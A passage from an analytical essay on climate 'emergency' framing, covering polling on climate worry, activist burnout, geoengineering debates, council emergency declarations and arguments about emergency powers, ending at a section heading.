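Even people living through the war in Ukraine have not stopped worrying about the climate. Błaszczyk and Dyczek analysed a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from autumn 2023. Just over half said the war had changed their lives completely, and 49 per cent were rather or very worried about suffering from climate-related weather within three years. Re.Climate's *Finding Hope in a Time of Crisis* says the study shows that concern increased after the war began, but a single survey can't show an increase.

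### Worry has held up better than priority

The World Risk Poll covered 140 countries in 2025. According to Gallup's *Wealthy Nations Don't See Their Own Climate Anxiety*, 40 per cent of adults called climate change a very serious threat to their country and 35 per cent a somewhat serious one. The combined figure is the highest since the poll began in 2019. In high-income countries, though, the share who called it very serious was 49 per cent, down five points from 2019.

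Part of the global rise comes from people who used to have no opinion, whose share fell from 18 to 11 per cent between 2019 and 2025. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Most people around the world are worried about climate change* puts the share of people who saw climate change as a threat in 2019 at over two-thirds. Among people who gave an opinion, the share was at least 81 per cent in 2019, compared with 84 per cent in 2025. So awareness has spread, but people who already had a view have probably not become much more worried.

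Other polls seem to show concern falling sharply. Clean Energy Wire's *War, health and economic hardship top global concerns, climate slips* reports an Ipsos survey of 40,000 people in 50 countries, in which 52 per cent named war among their top three concerns and only 31 per cent named climate change. In five European countries, including Germany, France and the UK, climate concern has dropped by 6.5 to 10 points since 2022.

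This survey asked people to rank their concerns, and a concern can fall in the ranking while worry about it stays the same. Suppose a man rates his worry about the climate at 8, prices at 7, his health at 6 and war at 4. Then a war breaks out, prices jump and he falls ill, and his other three ratings rise to between 8.5 and 9.5. He still rates his worry about the climate at 8, but it has fallen from first place to fourth and is no longer on a list of his top three. Concerns have to compete for places on a list that short, even if people's capacity for worry is not finite.

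Journalists often mistake growing worry about other issues for falling concern about climate change. Bruegel (2025), a Brussels think tank, surveyed nearly 8,000 people in five EU countries in 2024 and found that concern about climate change had not changed significantly since 2020, while worries about money and security had grown. In the Euronews article *Still supportive but increasingly sceptical*, Trindade Pereira (2025), apparently describing the same survey, reported that people had become "less concerned with climate change".

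The same difference explains an apparent contradiction in the British pandemic data. *COVID-19 led to a decline in climate and environmental concern* (Beiser-McGrath, 2022) compared a large election panel's answers from November 2019 and June 2020, the month in which Evensen and colleagues found little change. On a scale from 0 (full priority for the economy) to 10 (full priority for the environment), the average fell by just over a quarter of a point. The share who named climate change as the country's most important issue fell by less than one percentage point. Both questions made people choose between the climate and something else.

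A fall in priority still matters because a legislature has time for only so many bills, and a minister choosing between lower fuel prices and a carbon tax cares about what voters rank first. In an experiment summarized by Błaszczyk and Dyczek, Genschel and colleagues found that mentioning Covid-19 or Russian aggression lowered Europeans' support for climate policies compared with messages about the climate alone. Weber's warning about competition between risks is therefore sound as advice about attention, even though the evidence for a fixed amount of worry is poor.

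Competition for attention may also make people underestimate how much others worry about climate change. In high-income countries, 49 per cent see it as a very serious threat, but only 20 per cent think that most others do. People cannot observe their neighbours' worries directly, so when conversation turns to war and prices, they may conclude that others have stopped caring about climate change. Gallup did not test this explanation, but it warns that people who think they are alone in their concern are less likely to demand action.

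### Does the alarm wear out?

The classic account of fading public interest is older than the climate debate. In a 1972 essay on ecology, the American economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. A problem exists and experts worry about it, but the public takes little notice.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, which is confident that the problem can be solved quickly.
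3. People realize how much a solution would cost and who would have to pay.
4. Interest declines as some people become discouraged, others avoid a threatening subject and others get bored.
5. The issue receives only occasional attention, although the agencies and programmes set up earlier often carry on.

Only the boredom in stage four is clearly crisis fatigue. Downs also attributed the decline to the cost of a solution, and noted that by then another issue has usually begun to draw public attention. The cycle therefore mixes fatigue with competition for attention, and we can't tell them apart just by seeing attention rise and fall. Jarić (2023) notes that researchers have documented short-lived public attention to many global problems, including climate change and extinctions, and recommends making better use of the brief peaks.

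The number of new climate emergency declarations also follows a curve like Downs's, but campaigners were running out of English councils to recruit, so the slowdown doesn't necessarily mean that people were tired of the subject.

Evidence on habituation, the weakening of a response through repetition, is also indirect. Weber cites research in which technical experts saw nuclear power as less risky than the public did, and attributes the difference to daily familiarity. But this could also be because experts know more about reactors, and because people who fear reactors seldom choose to work with them. The seven-day headline experiment by Skurka, Myrick and Yang came closer to testing habituation. Fear levelled off after about six exposures and did not then decline, but a week is too short to show how people respond to years of alarm.

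Surges of Covid-19 displaced fearful climate tweets most strongly in 2020, less in 2021 and even less in 2022. This decline may be a sign that people had grown used to the pandemic, but vaccines had also made each infection less dangerous, so a weaker response was reasonable.

In the Reuters Institute's international surveys, the share of people who said they sometimes or often avoided the news rose from 29 per cent in 2017 to 38 per cent in 2022. The most common complaint in 2022 was too much coverage of politics and Covid-19. Someone who stops watching the news because of pandemic coverage will also miss reports about the climate, whatever words the reporters use.

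None of this evidence separates emergency language from other possible causes. The five-point fall in rich countries coincided with emergency declarations, but also with a pandemic, a war, high energy prices and sharper party conflict over climate policy.

A declining response may reflect relief rather than fatigue. Weber describes a "single action bias", in which people worried about a risk take one step against it and then stop, apparently because that step has relieved the worry. In the early 1990s, farmers concerned about global warming typically changed how they grew crops, changed how they sold them or lobbied the government, but hardly ever did more than one of these. The Argentine experiment found no such bias in its farmers' hypothetical plans, but found signs of it in what they did on their own farms. If voters relax because their council has declared an emergency, a survey would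 show the same decline as if they were tired of the subject, but repeating the alarm less often would not restore their concern.

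## What emergency framing does to climate activists

Voters may relax once their council has declared an emergency, but campaigners who take the word seriously tend to work harder. *Climate emergency and securitization politics* (Albert, 2022) reports that the American organizer Margaret Klein Salamon wants the public as well as governments to enter the "emergency mode" that Spratt described, and to feel the urgency themselves. Climate activists have tried living in that state for years. Advocates of emergency language expect it to energize activists, while critics expect it to wear them out. Both could be right if urgency first draws people in and binds them together, then exhausts them when a deadline passes without success.

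### Fear, anger and joining a group

Surveys link strong feelings about the climate to activism. *Examining the relationship between climate concern, climate anxiety and climate action* found that people in Britain with more climate anxiety are more likely to be activists. Green Queen's *The Most Powerful Emotion Driving Climate Change Activism is Anger* reports a survey of about 2,000 Norwegians in which the link with activism was seven times stronger for anger than for hope.

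Such surveys can't show whether the feeling or the activism came first. *Activist Burnout Among Climate Justice Activists in Austria* (Lord, Reilly and Löffler-Stastka, 2025) describes an Austrian activist, given the pseudonym Hazel, who was optimistic on joining. Until then, Hazel had managed to suppress the worst of the news, but that became impossible once activism meant dealing with the crisis every day.

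Groups also try to control what their members feel. Jochen Kleres and Åsa Wettergren (2017) interviewed climate activists about fear, hope, anger and guilt. *Postapocalyptic narratives in climate activism* (de Moor, 2021) reports that the activists they interviewed in richer countries often felt afraid and hopeless but thought these feelings unproductive, so their groups had unwritten rules about how to handle them. *‘Courage without the certainty of a happy ending’* (Giæver and Russell, 2024) adds that the activists tried to calm their anger and mostly rejected guilt. If the Norwegian survey is right about anger, calming it may reduce a group's energy.

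Giæver and Russell interviewed 30 activists, 23 of them from Extinction Rebellion. Many felt cut off from people who didn't share their view of the crisis, and joining a group relieved the loneliness. Some compared the atmosphere to wartime and said it produced strong feelings of love among members. It could also turn into "depressed servitude", in which people kept working while believing that everyone was going to die anyway. This is reasonable evidence that a shared sense of emergency bonds people, although these activists had chosen a movement that encourages members to talk about such feelings.

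### When the deadline passes

The 2009 United Nations climate summit in Copenhagen is the best example of a missed deadline. Campaigners presented it as the last chance to deal with climate change, and record numbers of activists turned out. When the summit failed, many stopped campaigning, and de Moor writes that the movement regained its strength only in the run-up to the Paris summit of 2015. Organizers in Paris had learned from this and described their summit as a stepping stone. From 2018, Extinction Rebellion and the school strikers returned to "now or never" framing.

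The sequence fits the critics' account, but the recession after 2008 also lowered public concern about the climate in Britain and the United States. A climate movement might have shrunk then regardless of what it had said about Copenhagen.

Lord and colleagues interviewed five people who had needed to stop or sharply reduce their climate activism because of stress. Hazel thought climate activism was unusual in having a deadline, and added that "what we're fighting for today should have happened 30 years ago". Another activist, Sunny, wanted to be able to say later that she had done everything she could. Someone with that standard can always find more to do, and a third activist, Rose, pointed out that nobody in the movement ever says "that's enough".

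Overwork can then lead to more overwork, as members burn out and leave their share to the others. Suppose a campaign needs 200 hours of work a week and has 20 members, who do ten hours each. If five burn out and leave, the remaining 15 must do more than 13 hours each. If another five leave, the last ten must do 20. A group could prevent this by taking on less, but people who believe they are in an emergency find that hard to justify. Sunny reasoned that the workload would never fall with only 20 people, and didn't consider taking on less.

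One of the five, Beppo, fits this account less well. He said the climate catastrophe made him feel sad rather than pressured. His stress came from having to calm colleagues who treated every problem as a reason to panic. He left after he stopped believing in confrontational protest, a belief he thought had helped him bear the stress until then.

Lord and colleagues selected people who had burned out, so their study can't show how common burnout is or whether deadlines make it more common. They cite an estimate that burnout affects 50 to 60 per cent of activists across social movements, many of which have no deadline. Giæver and Russell also describe research on Amnesty International, where paid activists regarded looking after themselves as self-indulgent. Emergency framing may add to burnout, but activists evidently burn out without it too.

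### Who leaves

Comparing activists who left with those who stayed gives a better idea of why people leave. For *Why do climate activists stay and why do they leave?* (2026), Castiglione, Waltzer and colleagues interviewed 35 young activists from three Californian organizations in 2022, asking what had kept each person involved and what had made staying involved difficult.

| What activists mentioned | Still active (18 people) | Had left (17 people) |
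|---|---|---|
| Burnout or overwork, as an obstacle | 14 | 9 |
| Disagreement with the group's strategy, as an obstacle | 3 | 9 |
| Lack of community, as an obstacle | 3 | 8 |
| Hopelessness or "doomism", as an obstacle | 1 | 6 |
| Climate anxiety, as a motive | 6 | 12 |
| Anger and moral outrage, as a motive | 9 | 3 |

Burnout was a more common complaint among activists who stayed than among those who left. It doesn't force everyone out, and people still doing the work may be more aware of it than people looking back. Hopelessness fits what critics of emergency language would predict, and so does anxiety, which motivated more of those who later left. But Castiglione and colleagues compared 61 codes, so a few gaps of this size would appear by chance. When they grouped the codes into broader factors, no difference remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

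Several of the people who had left a group were still organizing in trade unions, teaching or doing other local work that they saw as connected to the climate, so leaving didn't always mean giving up.

*Remaining in or leaving climate activism* (Eklöf, Vestergren and colleagues, 2025) found similar reasons for leaving in interviews with 13 current and 13 former members of Extinction Rebellion Sweden. Former members had stayed for 1.4 years on average, while current members had been involved for 2.5 so far. Besides burnout and doubts about impact, people described conflicts, unclear decision-making in a group that officially had no leaders, and difficulty finding a role. A long view of results, strong friendships and a group that accepted different levels of commitment helped people stay.

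Most of these obstacles would affect other volunteer groups too, but guilt is more closely connected to the emergency. *Climate Activism and Coping With Eco-Emotions* (Eklöf, Vestergren and Klöckner, 2026), a second analysis of the same interviews, reports that participants said Extinction Rebellion encouraged them to balance action with rest. Some former members had felt too guilty and responsible to do this and became exhausted. Encouragement to rest may not help much if the group's main message is that there is no time left.

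Replacing fear with hope isn't a complete answer either. *Voices of a generation* describes Karen Nairn's New Zealand study, in which young activists who had started out hopeful burned out and withdrew.

### Activists who think it is too late

Activists who believe that catastrophe can no longer be prevented would presumably be the first to quit if missed deadlines destroyed motivation. In 2018, the sociologists Carl Cassegård and Håkan Thörn called this outlook "postapocalyptic" environmentalism, which treats the disaster as already under way or unavoidable. They distinguished it from "apocalyptic" environmentalism, which warns of a disaster in order to prevent it. Their later book, *Post-Apocalyptic Environmentalism*, traces the postapocalyptic outlook's growing influence partly to disillusionment after the Copenhagen climate summit.

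Their examples include the Dark Mountain collective, a group of writers and artists who try to help people adapt to loss rather than prevent it. In *Eco-Miserabilism and Radical Hope*, the political theorist Thaler defends such writers against the charge of fatalism, arguing that they keep a hope that doesn't depend on saving the present civilization. Thaler reads them fairly but doesn't show what happens to a campaign whose members come to agree with them.

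De Moor carried out 46 interviews in Malmö, Hamburg, Antwerp, Bristol and Manchester between 2017 and 2020, and spent five weeks observing a Bristol group that campaigned for zero carbon by 2030. Most activists thought that some disasters had already begun and others were still preventable, and many seriously doubted that the world would act in time. One Bristol activist who was working to achieve the 2030 goal said of it, "I believe that is necessary. I believe it is not going to happen."

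Activists coped with despair mostly by keeping it out of planning meetings. Some Extinction Rebellion groups held separate sessions for sharing it, while other groups spent their meetings on the practical details of the next event. A Manchester activist admitted that the hope of success might be a delusion but thought people would stop campaigning without it.

The arrangement kept people working but also kept them from discussing what to do if they failed. Few groups campaigned on adaptation, such as protecting poorer neighbourhoods from floods and heat, and many activists regarded it as defeatist. De Moor had looked for groups that worked on adaptation, so finding few is stronger evidence of neglect than it would be in an ordinary sample. The main exception was Antwerp, where the city invited residents to help plan green spaces that would absorb heat and floodwater.

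The activists Giæver and Russell studied coped in another way, by trying not to become attached to the outcome. They acted because they thought it right, whether or not it would work. One had previously thought of herself as a fighter for the planet and had ended up empty and burned out. For activists who are detached from the outcome, a missed deadline no longer means they have failed, but a movement that cares less about results might also be slower to notice that its tactics aren't working.

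### Does taking part protect activists?

Activism might relieve distress as well as cause it. Schwartz and colleagues (2022) tested this with 284 US adults aged 18 to 35, a sample described in the review *Exploring eco-anxiety among women amid climate-induced heat*. People with more climate anxiety had more symptoms of general anxiety. But among those who took part in collective action, one form of climate anxiety was less closely linked to depression. Individual actions such as recycling made no such difference.

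Activists may have this kind of buffer and still not feel better on average. In *Climate Change Worry in Italian Young Adults*, the more engaged activists were more confident that they could make a difference, but they were also more worried and had worse mental health. Both results can hold if activism weakens the effect of worry but activists worry much more. Because both studies surveyed people only once, they can't show whether activism protects people or whether depressed people are less likely to join.

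*A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people's collective environmental action* (Thompson, Curtin and colleagues, 2026) followed 241 young people in the UK for a year from January 2024. At the start, 151 were environmental activists or volunteers and 90 were neither. After six months, climate distress had risen among the activists and volunteers relative to the comparison group, but so had wellbeing, hope and social connection. After twelve months, their combined score for distress and its effects on daily life had fallen below its starting level relative to the comparison group, and their wellbeing was still higher.

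This is the best evidence that distress among activists can pass. The rise at six months may have had little to do with activism itself, because that survey was in the summer of 2024, during the hottest year on record worldwide, when some British activists were facing long prison sentences. The gain in wellbeing is also hard to interpret, because 5.6 points on a scale from 7 to 35 is very large for people who were already active when the study began.

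Only 127 of the 241 completed the final survey, and dropout can reverse a result if the people who leave fared differently from those who stay. Suppose 100 activists start with an average wellbeing of 6 out of 10. Sixty thrive and rise to 7, while 40 burn out, fall to 3 and stop answering. The true average has dropped to 5.4, but the survey average is 7. Thompson and colleagues adjusted for the starting characteristics of people who tended to drop out, but that can't detect a later collapse in wellbeing.

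This problem is worse in most research on activists, which includes only people who are still active. The two studies that interviewed people who had left reached them through invitations or mutual contacts, which probably missed anyone who left on bad terms. None of these studies of activists assigned the emergency frame at random. A movement could do this fairly easily by randomly giving new local groups material built around either a deadline or the idea that every tonne of carbon counts. A year later, it could contact everyone who joined, including those who left.

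### Two groups that gave up disruption

Extinction Rebellion's British branch announced on the last day of 2022 that it would "temporarily shift away from public disruption as a primary tactic". In a statement headed "We Quit", the group said that emissions were still rising, that very little had changed and that tactics had to evolve. It asked supporters to put attendance before arrest, and called for 100,000 people to gather at Parliament in April 2023. The shift was partial, and in June 2024 the group's supporters blockaded Farnborough, an airport for private jets.

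Just Stop Oil, which shared a co-founder with Extinction Rebellion, gave almost the opposite reason for stopping. It began in 2022, demanding that the government end new oil and gas licences, and its supporters blocked roads and threw soup at the glass over a Van Gogh painting. In March 2025 it announced that it was "hanging up the hi vis" because its demand had become government policy. The Labour government elected in 2024 had promised not to license new fields. Just Stop Oil held its last street protest in London in April 2025 and said it was preparing a new strategy.

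Neither group said that emergency language had exhausted its members, although groups have little reason to admit it. Extinction Rebellion's best-known deadline doesn't explain its decision either, because it changed tactics three years before the 2025 date by which it had demanded net zero emissions. Much of the damage to the movement came earlier, when the pandemic halted the mass mobilization of 2019, as *What Moment for Climate Activism* notes.

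Parliament had also passed acts in 2022 and 2023 that gave the police more power over protests and created new offences, such as locking oneself to an object. In July 2024, a court jailed five Just Stop Oil activists for four or five years for planning to block the M25, London's orbital motorway. The Court of Appeal shortened those sentences in March 2025, less than three weeks before the group announced it was stopping. Prison removes experienced organizers even when they still have the energy to continue, and it makes recruitment harder even among people who fully accept the emergency.

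## Narrowed goals, quick fixes and what the declarations achieved

Campaigners have won more than two thousand climate emergency declarations. Critics made two opposite predictions about how governments would respond. The first was that they would pursue a carbon target at the expense of everything else, or turn to a technology that cools the planet quickly. The second was that they would do nothing. There is now enough evidence to start checking these predictions.

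### Hulme's case against a single target

Mike Hulme's 2019 essay in Issues in Science and Technology sets out the first worry most fully. His reasoning has five parts:

1. A government that declares an emergency puts one goal ahead of the rest.
2. In a climate emergency, that goal is net zero carbon emissions by a fixed date.
3. Carbon is a distant proxy for human welfare. It stands in for global temperature, which stands in for regional weather, which stands in for well-being, and well-being depends on countless other things.
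4. Attention and money are limited, so justice, health and development lose out unless they help to lower the carbon figure.
5. A country could therefore reach net zero and still become a worse place to live.

Hulme asks why nobody treats antimicrobial resistance as an emergency, although many health scientists think it a greater threat than climate change.

The third premise is true, but it isn't enough to establish his conclusion. A doctor who lowers a patient's blood pressure is also treating a proxy, but this still prevents strokes because high blood pressure helps cause them. Carbon emissions likewise cause warming. The doctor would be making a mistake only if she treated nothing else, so his argument depends on whether an emergency makes governments neglect other goals.

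Hulme's examples don't establish that. One, the carbon tax that President Macron abandoned in 2018, shows that a climate policy can fail if people find it unfair, but France's parliament didn't declare an emergency until the following year. The other is that efforts to decarbonize finance may leave poor people carrying more of the risk. A letter in Issues in Science and Technology's *Climate Emergency Hazard*, a forum of replies to the essay, agrees with Hulme on this. But its author, from Australia's national science agency, adds that regulators are acting to prevent a financial crisis, not because of the climate emergency as such. Any harm to poor people therefore didn't come from emergency language.

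Hulme considers two remedies. Governments could declare many emergencies, which would compete with one another, or they could pursue many goals within a single climate emergency. He prefers the second and suggests the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, a list of 17 goals and 169 targets that covers poverty, sanitation, jobs and inequality as well as the climate. Several goals make coalitions easier to form. A councillor who cares little about carbon may still vote to insulate homes because it lowers heating bills. But almost any policy advances at least one of 169 targets, so a government that misses its carbon target can always point to something else. Voters can tell whether a council has met a goal like net zero by 2030, even though it is crude.

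A professor of public affairs at the University of Wisconsin–Madison replied in the same forum that the risks Hulme describes are serious but worth taking. Cutting emissions takes millions of decisions over several decades, and the professor finds it hard to imagine nine billion people ignoring everything else for that long. The Cold War and the War on Terror absorbed enormous resources without becoming the only goal. Recessions, wars and health scares are more likely to distract governments from the climate than the climate is to distract governments from them.

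The reply appeared in the journal's winter 2020 issue, and Covid-19 soon became an example of another crisis breaking the focus on climate. But the point also weakens the professor's own case, because if other crises always break that focus, a declaration is unlikely to sustain the decades of effort it is supposed to start.

The professor also argues that 30 years of gradualism have achieved little, and that another 30 would leave governments in 2050 deciding, in the middle of a crisis, how to resettle millions of refugees and how much sunlight to block. Hulme fears the technology to block sunlight too, but he thinks emergency talk will bring it on.

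### Cooling the planet without cutting emissions

Solar geoengineering means reflecting a little more sunlight back into space. In the version researchers discuss most, aircraft would spray sulphate particles into the stratosphere, where winds would spread them around the world. Large volcanic eruptions do the same thing. Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines cooled the planet by about half a degree for a year or so after it erupted in 1991.

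The carbon dioxide stays in the air, so the oceans keep acidifying. The particles fall out within a year or two, so the aircraft have to keep replacing them, probably for many decades or longer according to the Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification*. Suppose greenhouse gases alone would have warmed the world by 2.0°C, and the particles hold it at 1.5°C. If the flights stop, most of the missing half degree could return within about a decade. At the current rate, half a degree of warming takes 25 years. For this reason, Hayes (2021) objects in *The climate emergency* that such measures have "no off-switch".

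The particles are attractive because they would start to cool the planet within months. Even if the world reached net zero tomorrow, temperatures would roughly stop rising but would not come down for a very long time. If only ten years remain to prevent a disaster, a 30-year path to net zero scores 3 on Lenton and colleagues' ratio, while a fleet of aircraft that could be ready in five years scores 0.5, so anyone who looks only at the ratio will choose the aircraft.

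The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen argued in 2006 that using particles to dim the sun might be the only way out of a catastrophically warmer world. The prospect of a climate emergency then became a central argument for researching the idea, according to *Climate emergencies do not justify engineering the climate* (Sillmann, Lenton and colleagues, 2015). The group examined whether dimming the sun would help in the events that might count as a climate emergency. Its members include Hulme as well as Lenton, who later co-wrote the emergency formula, so people who disagree about whether climate change is an emergency agree that an emergency would not justify this response.

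| Possible emergency | Why dimming the sun would probably not help |
|---|---|
| An ice sheet or rainforest starts to tip | Warning signs are unreliable when warming is fast. By the time anyone notices, bringing back the old state would probably mean over-cooling the planet, and even that might fail. |
| A monsoon shifts abruptly | The shift is regional but the cooling is global, and it could disrupt rainfall further. |
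| Storms, floods or heatwaves multiply | It is unclear whether dimming would reduce them, and hard to prove that it had prevented or caused any one of them. |
| Food prices jump or unrest spreads | Particles can't repair supply chains or settle political conflicts. |

The dose of particles would also be hard to set, because engineers would choose it with climate models, and if the tipping came as a surprise, those models would have failed to predict it. A model that underestimates how strongly the climate responds to heating probably underestimates its response to cooling too, so the dose calculated with it would be too large.

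These are good reasons to doubt a last-minute rescue, but they matter less if governments start early. *Climate engineering reconsidered* accepts that one could argue for using the technology before any warning sign appears, to avoid crossing a threshold whose location is unknown, though it doubts that the benefits would justify the new risks. *Solar radiation modification is risky, but so is rejecting it* calls for balanced research, and neither case needs an emergency. A government that planned to dim the sun for most of a century would have to defend that as ordinary long-term policy by comparing its costs and benefits with those of the alternatives. In *The emergency framing of solar geoengineering*, Horton (2015), another member of Sillmann's group, also wanted a different approach, partly because scientists still disputed the evidence for tipping points.

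### Hulme and Rockström

After the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C, Johan Rockström, who would co-write the emergency formula the next year, said the report would push solar geoengineering to the top of the political agenda. "I'm very scared of this technology, but we need to turn every stone now," he said. Hulme replied that October, in *Against climate emergency*, that these were "dangerous thoughts from someone as influential as Rockström". He argued that people who take talk of cliff edges literally will accept desperate measures. He preferred policies worth having anyway, such as cleaner air, new energy technology (including nuclear power) and better education for women.

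Hulme (2026) returned to the technology in *Injecting particulates into the atmosphere isn't a magical fix*, without mentioning Rockström. He reuses the argument about proxies, which works much better here than it did against net zero. Emissions are at the start of the causal chain, so cutting them limits warming, ocean acidification and disrupted weather together. Particles act on temperature, in the middle of the chain, so they don't reduce acidification, and they could alter hurricane tracks or the Indian monsoon. Hulme overstates the case when he calls the apparent good an "illusion", since he and Sillmann's group had accepted that dimming the sun might reduce some kinds of extreme weather.

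Rockström seems to have since rejected solar geoengineering. Simmens (2025) asked him about it in an interview and, in *Planetary Boundaries*, described his answer as "definitive and dismissive". Simmens found Lenton dismissive too. In November 2026, in Inter Press Service's *COP31* (2026), Rockström warned that the world was dangerously close to irreversible tipping points, and called for faster emission cuts and the protection of forests. Two of the scientists most associated with the word "emergency" have therefore not drawn the conclusion that Hulme feared.

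Some people still see geoengineering as a possible emergency brake, as *If geoengineering is ever deployed in a climate emergency, transparency is key* (2026) notes. But much of the recent interest is commercial or strategic. DW's *Why scientists warn of privately funded geoengineering* (2026) reports that start-ups and investors are moving in, and Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026) finds that governments and companies increasingly want a strategic edge. Neither group needs the public to believe in an emergency, although a declared one would give them a convenient justification.

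### What councils did next

Local councils cannot deploy solar geoengineering, so their declarations can test only the claim about narrowed goals. Howarth, Lane and Fankhauser (2021), in *What next for local government climate emergency declarations?*, examined London, where 28 of the 32 boroughs declared an emergency between January 2019 and January 2020. They compared the declarations and interviewed 16 academics, policymakers and campaigners.

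The declarations support Hulme on one point. Twenty-six of the 28 boroughs set a date for net zero, and 22 of those chose 2030, but only three declarations mentioned adapting to a warmer climate. A council has more control over adaptation, and its residents benefit from it most directly. A flood defence in Greenwich protects the people who live there, while the benefit of the borough's emission cuts is spread across the whole world. Councils often deal with adaptation in separate long-term strategies, though, so leaving it out of a declaration doesn't mean they have dropped it.

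Most interviewees worried more about whether the declarations would lead to any action than about distorted priorities. Some described action plans that were still unfunded drafts a year later, and consultants who sold much the same plan to one council after another. A campaigner pointed out that councils have emergency funds and were not using them. Howarth and colleagues found exceptions outside London, in Oxford and Leeds, where declarations led to initiatives with encouraging budgets.

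Bromley, one of the four boroughs that refused to declare a climate emergency, set a net zero target of 2029, earlier than the targets of all but one of the boroughs that declared. The dates are hard to compare, though, because some targets cover the whole borough and others cover only the council's own operations.

In New Zealand, Nissen and Cretney interviewed activists, councillors and officials at two councils that had recently been through several crises. *Retrofitting an emergency approach to the climate crisis* (2021) reports that emergency language gave people hope but also caused tension. Local staff struggled to apply an emergency approach, already disputed for sudden disasters, to a problem as large and slow as climate change. Nissen and Cretney concluded that the approach could end up continuing the same politics. An opinion piece in AUT's *Climate emergency?* describes what looks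 like an extreme example in Auckland, where the council unanimously agreed to six non-binding commitments. Five began with the words "Continue to", and the sixth added a climate impact statement to committee reports.

*Experts split over effectiveness of climate emergency declarations* (Vowles, 2021) reports that few declarations worldwide had brought new plans, targets, administrative bodies or money by the time Patterson and colleagues published their review. Later figures for plans are better, at least in Victoria, the Australian state where the movement began. By the end of 2022, 39 of its 79 councils had declared an emergency, and 34 of those went on to write climate action plans, according to Climate Emergency Declaration's *Beyond the words*. In Britain, the Environmental Law Foundation, a charity, reviewed 376 local authorities, about 79 per cent of which had declared an emergency.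 Local Government Lawyer's *Environmental law charity calls on councils to match action with rhetoric* reports that many were aiming for net zero by 2030 but gave the target too little weight in their decisions. The charity also noted a lack of money and guidance from central government.

### Did declaring make the difference?

A plan written after an emergency declaration might have been written anyway. The Climate Mobilization, an American campaign group, found that governments that declared emergencies moved their zero-emission dates from 2050 to 2040, 2035 or earlier. But many governments tightened their targets in those years. To show that the declarations caused the change, a researcher would have to compare these governments with similar ones that did not declare emergencies.

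Even that comparison can mislead, because councils already keen on climate action are more likely to declare. In Victoria, 38 of the 39 councils that declared belonged to regional climate alliances. Carbon Copy's *Where Ambition Leads To More Action* found that British councils with more ambitious climate targets had cut emissions more. But its emissions data ended in 2019, when most of the declarations were made, so the cuts mostly came before the declarations.

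Suppose that in the five years before 2019, the councils that would later declare a climate emergency cut emissions by 15 per cent and the others cut them by 10 per cent. In the next five years, the cuts were 20 and 15 per cent. The gap was five points in both periods, so there is no sign that the declarations added anything, but someone who looked only at the later period could mistake the gap for an effect of declaring.

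Many German municipalities have set climate targets without declaring an emergency. Umweltbundesamt (2022), the federal environment agency, observed that municipalities were making more effort after the declarations, but could not say whether the declarations had caused or strengthened the trend towards earlier neutrality targets. In a later survey by the agency, 106 of 1,553 municipalities had declared an emergency or something similar, while 402 had a climate neutrality target. Even if all 106 had a target, the other 296 municipalities with one, nearly three-quarters of the 402, set it without a declaration. Only about 13 per cent of municipalities answered the survey, and those most interested in the climate were probably the most likely to reply.

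Local emissions may be the wrong thing to measure. Merton council in London said it had no direct control over 97.5 per cent of the borough's emissions. If it cut the emissions it did control to zero, the borough's total would fall by 2.5 per cent, which a mild winter could easily hide. Budgets and staffing would be a better test, because a council decides those itself. A researcher could compare them before and after 2019 in councils that declared an emergency and in similar ones, like Bromley, that didn't.

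The same figures would test Hulme's claim that other goals suffer. If he is right, money should have moved from services such as housing or social care towards carbon. None of these studies reports such a shift, though they mostly covered climate policy and could have missed cuts elsewhere. The usual complaint is that the money never came. Harvey-Scholes of the University of Exeter analysed 237 British declarations in 2019 and found that they commonly called for national government to provide powers and resources. The typical result therefore seems to have been a target date and a plan with few new resources. Goals narrowed on paper, but most councils had too little money to spend on the target for it to displace much else.

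The objection about quick fixes may apply best to the declarations themselves. One campaigner told Howarth and colleagues that declaring was "probably easier than doing anything else". A council under pressure can satisfy a packed public gallery in one evening with a vote that costs nothing, which is what McHugh and colleagues mean by a placebo policy.

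## Emergency powers and the temptation to suspend democracy

Councils could declare a climate emergency in an evening because the vote gave them no new powers. National governments do have emergency powers, and some critics fear that a public used to hearing about a climate emergency will one day let a government use them. A few writers have argued openly for using such powers.

### How emergencies loosen the law

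The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, gave the classic account of the state of exception in the 1920s. As Stacey summarizes it, nobody can foresee or fully define an emergency grave enough to threaten the state, so no law can specify when one exists or what to do about it. Someone has to decide, and for Schmitt, whoever does is the true sovereign, and the law does not bind them while they respond.

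A legislature can decide in advance who may declare an emergency, how long it lasts and who reviews it, even without knowing what the emergency will be. Hospitals do the same when they settle who takes charge in a disaster. But such rules can fail. Article 48 of Germany's Weimar constitution let the president rule by decree, and it helped the Nazis take power by largely legal means.

The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben worries about pockets of exceptional power that build up inside the legal order and stay there. In *State of Exception* (2005) he argues that governments rarely suspend the whole legal order, but that the people caught in these pockets lose the law's full protection. After the attacks of September 2001, for example, Britain imprisoned foreign terrorism suspects without trial. In 2004 the country's highest court ruled against the detentions, although the judges largely left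 it to politicians to say whether an emergency existed. A court can therefore limit what a government does about an emergency without deciding whether there is one.

Securitization theory describes how an issue comes to justify emergency powers. Barry Buzan and colleagues, whose approach became known as the Copenhagen School, proposed that this begins when someone with standing presents the issue as a threat to the existence of something people value. If the audience accepts this, it will also accept measures that the usual rules forbid. For example, a minister might say that a drought threatens the nation's survival, but the army could seize private wells only if voters believed it.

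By this standard, climate change is a failed securitization, because no state has suspended democratic procedure to cut emissions. Albert cites Johannes Kester and Benjamin Sovacool, who think a partial success would be more dangerous than a full one. If alarm persuaded the government but not the public, the government would have to impose its measures by force, which they expect would push the country towards a police state.

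### Writers who accepted the conclusion

James Lovelock, the British scientist who proposed that life on Earth helps regulate its own environment, told the Guardian in 2010 that climate change might be as severe as a war. "It may be necessary to put democracy on hold for a while," he said, adding that even the best democracies do this when a major war approaches. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because although Britain postponed its general election during the Second World War, Parliament kept sitting and helped force out a prime minister in 1940.

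David Shearman and Joseph Wayne Smith went further than Lovelock, who wanted to pause democracy. *The Climate Change Challenge and the Failure of Democracy* (2007) argued that liberal democracy was itself the cause of environmental destruction and that authoritarian government by experts should replace it. They didn't offer existing autocracies as models, because those had embraced economic growth as eagerly as anyone, so their proposal has no working example. Climatologists also have no special knowledge of policy questions such as how much extra a pensioner should pay for heating, and the proposal leaves open how citizens would remove an expert who turned out to be wrong.

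### Mittiga's argument from safety

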